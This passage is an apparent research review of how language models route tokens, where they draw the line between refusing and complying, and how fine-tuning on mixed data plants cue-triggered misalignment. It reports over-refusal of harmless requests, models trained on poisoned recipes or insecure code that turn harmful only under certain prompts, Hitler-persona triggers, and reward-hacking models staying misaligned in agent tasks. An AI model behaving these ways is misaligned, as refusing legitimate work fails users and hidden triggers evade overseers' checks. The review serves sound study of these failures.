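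Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Token Gradient Conflict in Mixture-of-Experts for Large Vision-Language Model*, trained the router to respond directly to interference between tokens. Their model, MoE-LLaVA, answers questions about images and has four experts per layer. Before each update, they calculated the gradient each token would produce on its expert's weights, and the average gradient for that expert. They marked a token if its gradient was more than 90 degrees from the average. For example, if an expert had a single weight and gradients of 3, 2 and −1, the average would be about 1.3, and they would mark the third token because its gradient has the opposite sign. An extra loss then lowered the router's score for that expert on the marked tokens. This loss can't indicate which expert would suit a marked token better, because experts that didn't process the token have no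 gradient for it.

The conflict Yang and colleagues describe is interference, because the tokens are different inputs. When they trained a model on the extra loss alone, the gradients within each expert became more similar. The ordinary router had therefore been sending some tokens whose gradients pointed in different directions to the same expert.

Separating them raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.1 points in like-for-like comparisons, for example from 57.3 to 58.0. The paper also reports a rise from 54.9 to 61.0 over a longer list of benchmarks, but there the improved model had about 50% more training data. The method's gain was largest with the bigger and more varied dataset (1.1 points, against 0.6 for the same model with less data), as one would expect if varied data cause more interference. Still, gains this small suggest either that interference within experts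 did little harm or that the method removes only part of it.

### Adding a loss for the task

Developers can also specify which division the router should make. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) first proves that a transformer with one sparse layer can give every task its own expert. A task here consists of sentence templates, such as "… is in …", and a table of facts, such as the pairing of Paris with France. One part of the attention step picks out the template and another picks out the subject. The router uses only the template as its cue, and the chosen expert looks up the fact. The number of units an expert needs depends on the size of its own task, not on the number of other tasks. The proof builds the weights by hand, so it shows that this solution exists but not that training would find it.

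Their experiment suggests that ordinary training does not separate tasks into different experts. They trained one-layer models on facts from up to 50 relations, such as where something is located, with 200 pairs of names for each. Some models were trained only to predict the next token, some also had a load-balancing loss, and some had a task-routing loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the router gives to the expert assigned to the token's task. In the routing patterns they show, for 20 tasks and 7 experts, tasks lined up clearly with experts only under the task-routing loss. But all three kinds of model had similar accuracy in most settings. The models without the task-routing loss learned the same facts using experts that shared the tasks, so good performance on separate tasks doesn't show that a model has separate experts for them.

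Routing by a fixed rule has helped in one study and hurt in another. In the Wikipedia models of Falke and colleagues, reserving four experts for each language gave better predictions than any learned router, but only when the rule was limited to the roughly half of tokens most typical of one language. When it covered every token, predictions were worse than with learned routing. Yang and colleagues assigned whole examples to experts by task, and performance fell on seven of the eight benchmarks. Each example in their model mixes image and text tokens, so one label per example may be too coarse.

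### From experts to aims

Routing records show which weights a model used for each token, but selecting weights for a token is a much smaller step than deciding which objective to follow. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 sparse layers and selects 8 experts per token in each, so a 500-token reply involves 192,000 expert selections. The decision to help or refuse could depend on any number of these selections, as well as on the attention steps, which use the same weights for every token.

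Experts can specialise without having separate goals. For example, an assistant could use largely different experts to refuse the same dangerous request in German and in Thai while following a single policy. The same experts could also produce an answer to one request and a refusal to another, because the units inside an expert can act as gates, as they do in dense models, which have no router.

Experiments that change the routing are more informative. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's refusals on or off, so those experts take part in the switch. They might recognise dangerous subjects or produce the wording of a refusal, but neither role would amount to a separate objective. A more direct test would keep the requests the same, change which experts process them, and measure whether the model loses more or less helpfulness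 for each gain in harmlessness.

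## The boundary between refusing and complying

The conflict between refusing and complying is the most thoroughly measured one in deployed language models. Researchers have written many thousands of test requests near the line between harmless and harmful. Models' responses to them show how sharply the models switch from answering to refusing, and whether they switch in the right place.

### Why refusals spill over

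Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with answers. Log loss is lowest when a model refuses with a probability equal to the share of refusals among the training requests it cannot tell apart. Suppose 95 of the 100 training requests that contain the word "kill" are harmful. A model that has learned to detect only the word will refuse any request containing it 95% of the time, even a question about killing weeds. If developers add 90 harmless requests with the same word, half of all such requests are harmful, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

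*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. It contains 250 of these safe questions, including where to buy a can of coke and how to gut a fish, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused many of the safe ones. The researchers attribute this to lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to particular words. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data.

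Refusals can also spread well beyond the subject of the training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Ideally, the probability of refusal would be 1 for every request for manipulation and 0 for everything else. In a trained network, the probability changes more gradually, because separating similar inputs takes a steep slope, and high probabilities of refusal extend past the intended boundary. Training the model only on refusals of harmful political requests raised its refusal rate from 9% to 85% on such requests and from 2% to 74% on XSTest's safe questions.

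They then added pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless request fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful one fell only from 92% to 88%. The two training sets differed in other ways too, so the pairs may not account for the whole change, but the result is what we would expect from the "kill" example, since the model has to find a better cue when harmless requests share the suspicious features of harmful ones.

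### Replies that partly refuse

Most tests of refusal count only two outcomes. XSTest has three labels: full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which is any mix of the two. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used the same labels for newer models' replies to 340 similar safe prompts. In both studies, people labelled the replies.

| Model | Tested in | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
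|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original safety instructions | 2023 | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no added instructions | 2023 | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 2023 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 6.4% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2025 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 2025 | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2025 | 23.4% | 4.0% |

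Partial refusals are fairly common in some of these models, but few of the examples blend refusing with complying. Asked for good ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal and then answered the question in full. Yuan and Nie's partial-refusal label also covers misunderstandings and replies in which a model says it does not know Harry Potter's passport number. Compromises, on the other hand, can be classed as full refusals, because Röttger and colleagues use that label for replies that only suggest an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it.

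Current models rarely refuse XSTest's safe questions, so the benchmark has little over-refusal left to measure. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of these questions. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, they consistently refused 15% to 45%. These rates exclude partial refusals.

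Responses between refusing and complying are easier to see with harder requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in sets of three. The tasks in a set differed only in the protein, which was harmless, borderline or dual-use, meaning it had both legitimate and dangerous applications. On the dual-use tasks, nine of the 18 models that the paper classes as frontier tended to hedge but still give some help.

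Replies that do decline are firmer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no hedging in the refusals of 16 models. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro compromised by doing something else in 67% of the replies in which it did not do what the user asked. It offered other help in only 13% of them.

Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the language model. Providers may run one to block a request before the model has finished, or even started, its reply. On one set of difficult harmless prompts, *Door-in-the-Face* found that such a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments, providers' systems stopped 3,696 replies from four Claude models, and only 24 of these contained any text from the model. Because designers build this kind of gate into a deployed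 product, a sharp boundary between refusing and complying may reveal little about the network behind it.

### How sharp the boundary is, and where it lies

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for harmless requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another. They built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts, by taking 2,000 prompts from existing tests and generating five paraphrases of each. They kept a paraphrase if it was close enough in meaning, was not a near-copy, and had a mid-range score from automatic safety classifiers. They then gave every prompt to nine models. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

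For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They then scored how much the model's word representations, word probabilities and perplexity changed between the refused and accepted prompts. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that scored at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%, so two models can refuse equally often and still have differently shaped boundaries.

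The confusion rate is hard to interpret, however, because the score rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike inside the model, and the five neighbours need not be paraphrases of the same request. So 40.9% is not necessarily the share of Mistral's refusals that contradict its answer to a paraphrase. Counting the groups of paraphrases that received both answers and refusals would have been more direct.

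ParaGuard also cannot show how wide the transition zone is. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a change in probability from 49% to 51% could turn an answer into a refusal, just as a change from 1% to 99% would. Repeated sampling can distinguish these cases. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Opus 5.5 chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one task, it refused on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the certain outcome came first. The boundary was steep, but it depended on the order of the options, which should not matter. These refusals came with a safety filter's code but no reason.

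*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each had three wordings. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

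For most requests, a model answered all three wordings or refused all three. GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on 75 of the 300 requests, the two Claude models on 32 to 38 and Llama on 18. Gondil reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models are rarely near an even split between refusing and complying. But with three replies, the rate can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so almost no request could have fallen in that range. Even a request with an exact 50% chance of refusal would get three matching replies a quarter of the time. The number of mixed results is better evidence, and suggests that a modest but real share of these requests fall in the transition zone.

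Prediction was less accurate near the boundary, as it must be if the outcome is partly random. On requests that Sonnet 4.5 refused about a third of the time, it correctly predicted whether it would refuse in 77.8% of cases, compared with about 67% for always guessing that it would comply. The difference suggests that some of the variation depended on the wording rather than chance, although there were too few such requests to be sure.

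### What the scoring hides

The scoring behind much of this evidence may make behaviour look more like a switch than it is. Anonto and colleagues labelled each reply as accepted or rejected by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". Gondil began with four labels, including partial refusal and partial compliance, but merged them into two for the main analysis.

When Gondil counted only full refusals as refusals, instead of including partial ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. The predictions were the same, so at least 32% of its replies to these requests must have been partial refusals, often of the form "I can't do this, but I can do that". Llama's accuracy barely changed, because it nearly always refused or complied outright.

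Automatic judges can miss partial refusals even when they have a label for them. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 to sort the XSTest replies into their three categories. It labeled 5.6% of Llama 2's replies to safe questions as partial refusals, while people had labeled 21.6% that way. For Mistral with safety instructions, the figures were 0.4% and 9.2%.

Some evidence supports keyword scoring. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a comparison on XSTest in which keyword scores were close to the judgements of three human annotators. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 replies that a keyword filter had flagged, and 63 were real refusals. Every match at the start of a reply was correct, and the four errors came from phrases inside long answers. But this check also had only two categories, so it could confirm that the filter finds refusals but couldn't show how many of the other replies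 gave partial help.

A keyword filter would count some blends of refusal and compliance as answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes one such blend, a reply that gives general information too vague to act on and contains no explicit refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) instead used a trained classifier, which agreed with the majority of three people on 89.5% of XSTest replies. The paper describes the unclear cases as replies that asked for clarification or mentioned a limitation and then partly helped.

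The objection is therefore right about requests near the boundary, where a two-way label can hide a large middle category. It is weaker for plainly safe requests. People hand-labelled all the replies behind the table of XSTest-style results, and even Llama 2 with its original instructions fully answered or fully refused 78% of the time.

### How a probability becomes a single reply

A model that is equally likely to refuse or answer a request can still give a reply that is entirely a refusal or entirely an answer. It writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the first token can largely settle which kind of reply follows. Suppose 90% of the model's refusals but only 1% of its answers begin with "Sorry". Once it has sampled "Sorry", the probability of a refusal rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. If it samples any other first token,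 the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.99), or about 9%.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, call the few steps in which a feature of the output is settled a critical window. Their theory treats a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs. To find the window, one can cut the end off a finished cat story and let the model write a new ending. The new version is still about a cat if only the last few words were cut, but it may be about a dog if the cut removed the first mention of the cat. The window lies between these two cuts.

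They prove that the position of the window depends on how easily one could use the remaining text to tell the groups apart. If that text fits cat stories and dog stories equally well but clearly rules out everything else, rewriting it produces cat and dog stories in nearly their original proportions. The proof makes no assumptions about what the groups look like and applies to image generators as well as language models.

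The window is short when each token reveals a lot about which group the output belongs to. In one of the paper's examples, the output is a series of steps up or down. One group steps up with probability 0.5 + Δ and the other with probability 0.5 − Δ, and the length of the window is proportional to 1/Δ². Reaching odds of 99 to 1 on the right group takes about four steps on average when Δ = 0.4 and 60 when Δ = 0.1. Refusals and answers usually differ within the first few words, so their window should be near the start.

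In exceptional cases, a reply switches between complying and refusing partway through. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 31 replies in which a model began by complying and then refused. The refusal started after a median of 22 tokens, and within 64 tokens in all but one reply. Llama 2's reply about killing time began with a refusal and then gave advice.

Li and colleagues also found critical windows when three small open models solved mathematics and reasoning problems, often where a model made a mistake. Their theory explains why a reply settles on one of the groups available to the model, but it does not limit what those groups can be. If training had taught a model to write half-answers, sampling could settle on one just as quickly.

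### More than one dial

Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. If safety training only moved this threshold, it would trade helpfulness for safety. For example, let the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 3 apart. With the threshold halfway between the centres, the model refuses 6.7% of harmless requests and complies with 6.7% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 changes these rates to 15.9% and 2.3%. If models differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would always comply with fewer harmful ones.

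*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found no such pattern in 21 open-weight models. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with harmful compliance (r = −0.032). The table shows five of the models on OR-Bench, a large set of prompts for measuring over-refusal. The last column gives the distance between the two bell curves that would produce each pair of rates.

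| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | – |

Llama and DeepSeek differ mostly in their threshold for refusing: Llama refuses many more harmless requests, and DeepSeek complies with many more harmful ones. Airavata is worse than Qwen on both measures. A different threshold alone cannot explain this, so Airavata is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The differences between models are only a rough guide, because the audit counts a reply as harmful compliance only if its content is unsafe. A model can therefore score well by giving a safe answer to a harmful prompt, which a single threshold between answering and refusing does not account for.

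With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40, so the audit does not rule out a moderate trade-off. Weidener and colleagues report that the earlier study introducing OR-Bench, which covered 32 models, found that safer models refused more harmless requests. The trade-off can also be severe within a single model. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on political refusals, unsafe replies on three broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, while over-refusal rose to 74%. The audit is therefore evidence against a single trade-off shared by all models, but any one model may still have to give up some helpfulness for safety if its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests stays fixed.

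Weidener and colleagues provide further evidence that how often a model refuses is separate from how accurately it refuses. Grok 4.20 was the best of the models they tested at refusing riskier tasks and accepting safer ones, but it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse on the same measure than earlier versions and no better at detecting dual-use tasks.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found that models from one family behave alike across generations and sizes, which suggests that a developer's training methods largely determine when its models refuse. The shared behavior includes which cues trigger a refusal. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, apparently because it had learned to treat mentions of the group as a sign of danger.

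### Both objectives in one reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on harmlessness, helpfulness, or both, and tested them on XSTest. A reward model should score a refusal above an answer for XSTest's unsafe questions, and an answer above a refusal for its safe ones. The harmlessness specialists were right on 98.7% of the unsafe questions and 5.8% of the safe ones, while the helpfulness specialists were right on 11.5% of the unsafe questions and 91.4% of the safe ones. The harmlessness specialists therefore preferred refusals, and the helpfulness specialists preferred answers, almost regardless of whether the question was safe.

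The mixed models were right 86.1% of the time on one side and 63.9% on the other, 13 and 27 points below the better specialist on each. But only the mixed models changed their preference much to suit the question. Joint training therefore taught them to switch, though not reliably. Even when a mixed model chose correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialist's, so it would provide a weaker training signal.

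The researchers traced part of the loss to the neurons that both objectives share. The overlap is about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random in the same numbers from each layer. Silencing the shared neurons cut the mixed models' accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Silencing the neurons linked to only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

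Tanwar and Atanasova copied each specialist's activity into the shared neurons and recorded +1 if both copies moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, or −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. The average on helpfulness tests was −0.04, which is too close to zero to show much, compared with 0.09 for random neurons. The evidence that the objectives clash inside shared neurons therefore comes mainly from harmlessness tests on small models. Sharing also does not force a network to blend its outputs, since a network can use the same units in several contexts and still switch cleanly between them.

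### Grading the reply instead of the request

Refusal training asks a model to sort requests into two classes, which is awkward if the same information could help a student or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example in which OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered one question about igniting fireworks in full and flatly refused another that asked for the same information. OpenAI's alternative scores the reply. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

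r = h × s

where h is how helpful the reply is, directly or indirectly, and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation makes s zero, and a minor one gives a value in between.

Multiplying the scores gives a different result from adding them. Suppose a full answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for help and 0 for safety, and a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0 and 0.1. A reply with half of the dangerous detail might score 0.5 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.2, while a general overview without that detail might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Choosing between the full answer and the refusal by coin toss earns only 0.05 on average, because the reward is calculated for each reply separately. A weighted sum can favor the extremes, or random mixtures of them, over the middle, but with this product the best reply is a compromise action.

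A sharp boundary can remain, but it now divides replies instead of requests. If the policy allows general information and forbids specific instructions, the highest reward goes to the most helpful reply that stays just within the policy. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI also teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The result is closer to switching among three responses than to smoothly blending refusal and compliance.

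OpenAI compared the two methods by training two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. People who compared the two versions on requests related to illicit behaviour rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

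GPT-5 had larger advantages over o3, but those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is the better test of the method. The helpfulness scores leave out unsafe replies, so the averages for the two versions cover somewhat different sets of replies. The safe-completion version did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests in the illicit category.

When the new models failed, the harm was usually less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, OpenAI's grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. One would expect this if a model that misjudges a request reveals a little too much instead of everything the user asked for.

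Models do not yet always give intermediate replies of this kind. *ALTSTEER* found that Llama 3.1 still often gave a short stock refusal to harmful requests, even under several methods meant to control how it responds to them.

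## Fine-tuning on mixed data and behaviour tied to incidental cues

Developers decide roughly where a model should start refusing, but models also learn boundaries that nobody planned. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, draws on data from many sources, and each source tends to have its own style of prompt and encourage its own behaviour. If one source encourages bad behaviour and another encourages good behaviour, the model could become slightly bad everywhere, or it could switch between the two behaviours depending on the prompt's style.

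Researchers have studied this with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025, a team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts 20% of the time, and to prompts that evoked coding 65% of the time.

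In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of preventing this. With most of them, models no longer showed the bad behaviour on standard tests but still had conditional misalignment, harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the harmful part of the training data.

### Poison in the fish recipes

In the first experiment, the training data contained only recipes. Every recipe with fish or seafood included something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, in a general version and one that mentioned fish or the sea.

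When fine-tuned with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% to one about guests for a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% to one from a user bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 0% for the general versions of these questions. None of the questions asked for a recipe, so the model had learned a broader behaviour than poisoning fish dishes. The fine-tuned model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, whereas models with unconditional misalignment had done worse.

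The three questions are selected examples, so their rates are not averages for the whole set. The separation was also less clear in GPT-4.1. With only 10% fish recipes, that model gave some misaligned answers to several general questions, and misalignment increased with the share of poisonous recipes.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

The second experiment mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations. Dubiński and colleagues asked the original eight questions with no added instructions, then again with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that required the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

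With this coding prompt, models fine-tuned on a mix containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the coding prompt, the rates were at most 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix up to 90% insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, also showed conditional misalignment after training on mixed data.

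Increasing the share of bad data from 20% to 90% added less than 3 points to GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour under the coding prompt. If the models had ignored the style of the prompt and averaged what they learned from the two kinds of data, they would have misbehaved much more often as that share grew, and about equally often in both tests. The small increase makes sense if the model treats code and chat as separate contexts. Changing the mix changes how often each context occurs in training, but nearly all the code is still insecure and nearly all the chat is still harmless.

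After training on insecure code alone, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts 20% of the time. When a tenth of the data was harmless chat, the rate fell below 0.4%. Insecure code alone includes no examples of good behaviour in other contexts, so nothing in the data limits the bad behaviour to code. The chat supplies those examples, and its style is the visible cue the model needs to switch between the two behaviours.

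Dilution therefore mostly confined the bad behaviour to a context instead of making the model mildly bad in all contexts. However, the main measure could miss a mild decline because it counts only answers that a judge model classes as misaligned. The TruthfulQA result is evidence against a general decline in the recipe model, but it is only one test.

Even with the coding prompt, most answers were fine. In the recipe experiment, repeating a single question also gave mostly good answers and a few bad ones, so the switch is probabilistic within its context rather than fixed by the question. One likely reason is that the test prompts contain conflicting cues. They ask a question typical of the chat data in a format typical of the code, which would put them in the transition zone between the two contexts. Consistent with this, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised misalignment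 less than a code template did.

This account does not explain every result. On some questions, including one that offered to grant the model a single wish, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code. To check whether this was noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models each at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. They conclude that the two kinds of data interact in a more complex way than dilution.

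### Harmless training afterwards

Training on the harmless data after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, removed much more of the bad behaviour. After 10,000 examples of harmless chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three models), and they came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none, so a little conditional misalignment probably remained.

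A likely reason is that the later data contain no insecure code, so nothing maintains the bad behaviour while the new training changes the weights. When the data are mixed, every pass reinforces both behaviours. The small networks of Flesch and colleagues similarly lost their first rule when trained on a second.

Later training can leave more misalignment in place if it covers only some of the contexts in which the model will work. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic on models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks and had become misaligned as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts brought misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models carried out tasks as agents.

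Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data lowers the loss in two ways, by changing how the model behaves in general and by tying bad behaviour to features of the training prompts. Harmless data counteract the general change because they contradict it directly, but they may not affect behaviour tied to cues that are absent from the harmless data.

### When a training prompt becomes the cue

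A third method, inoculation prompting, adds a prompt during training that explains the bad behaviour. For example, developers add the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code. Because the prompt can account for the insecure code, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. But this also makes the prompt a perfectly reliable cue for the bad behaviour.

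Dubiński and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 90 questions answered with details from Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, and about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format. The researchers then trained new models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". These models claimed to be Hitler almost every time when given that prompt, but nearly all of them rarely or never did so without it.

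A switch can be nearly complete when both the cue and the question closely match the training data. On the eight general questions, which are less like the training data, the same models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the prompt and 13% with it.

The cue was also broader than the exact prompt. The models sometimes claimed to be Hitler when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The first instruction produced the claim in up to 90% of replies from some models and in none from others, although the models differed only in their random training seed. An average over models can therefore hide large differences between them. With another inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under wording very close to the original, so the breadth of the cue varies.

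Two changes to the training data made such triggers weaker. In one experiment, models learned to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When the prompt was repeated, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the general questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, but 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning that explained why the model was giving a wrong answer. Empty reasoning sections alone lowered it to 6.3%, so much of the improvement may have come from the format.

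All of these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The researchers also knew which cues to look for, because they had chosen the data.

### Accidental cues in ordinary data

Models can learn cues of this kind even when nobody has added harmful examples. Murray and colleagues attribute this to what they call chunky post-training, in which developers combine separate chunks of data for the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each chunk teaches a particular behaviour, and any feature that happens to distinguish its prompts can become a cue for that behaviour.

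When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It evidently had the right sum, but something in the question made it contradict the user. The researchers then asked about 2+5=7 in many phrasings, 20 times each. Haiku rejected the sum every time for "Does 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never for "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Putting the left side in brackets stopped the error.

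Of the 60 wordings in their table, a few of which are repeats, 49 got the same verdict all 20 times. This boundary is much sharper than the one in the insecure-code experiments, but it makes no sense to a person, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the wording. A cue can therefore affect a model very reliably and still be hard to identify from outside.

The cause is easier to find in Tülu 3, an open model, because its developer, the research institute Ai2, published all the training data. Tülu 3 tends to answer formally worded questions with computer code, even when not asked to. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

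### Searching for failures and tracing them

Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find such behaviours automatically. A user describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a correct statement. SURF then picks up to five features at random from a long list, such as "The query is in Russian", and has a language model write a prompt that combines them. It typically does this 360 times per round. Another language model scores the tested model's replies for how badly they fail. SURF keeps the worst cases, and features that appear in many of them become more likely to be picked in the next round.

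The table gives the percentage of each search's 75 final results that really were failures of the type described. "Analysis" means focusing on a problem or instruction while ignoring something more important, such as the user's distress.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Analysis | Wrongly contradicting the user | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
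| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |
| Average | 73 | 65 | 33 | 20 | 7 |

SURF searches for prompts that cause the failures, so these figures do not estimate how often users encounter them. A model that very rarely refuses harmless requests could still score 100 if the search finds enough of the ones it does refuse. A low score is also weak evidence of safety, since the search may have missed prompts that cause failures. The comparison probably puts Tülu 3 at a disadvantage too, because the list of features came from its own training prompts.

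The table is more useful for comparing how easily the same search finds different failures. Refusals had the highest average score, followed by analysis and then, well behind, contradictions. Murray and colleagues suggest that refusals and contradictions misfire because they directly oppose other desirable behaviours, such as helping and following instructions. That would not explain the high scores for analysis. Unneeded mathematics was rare in almost every model. Opus 4.5 also differed on refusals from two other models by the same developer, which suggests that the problem is not inevitable.

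A second tool, TURF, traces a failure back to the training data. A language model first describes ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training response. For a given failure, TURF finds the 1,000 response features most similar to what went wrong. It then counts the features of the prompts paired with those responses and reports the most common one that also appears in the failing prompt. For Tülu 3's unneeded code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with very formal vocabulary.

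### Changing the data

Such a count shows only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also trained models on altered data. In about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples, a user asks when someone invented something they did not, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model corrects the mistake. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had learned to respond to the form of the question, which always signalled a false claim in these examples, instead of checking whether the claim was true.

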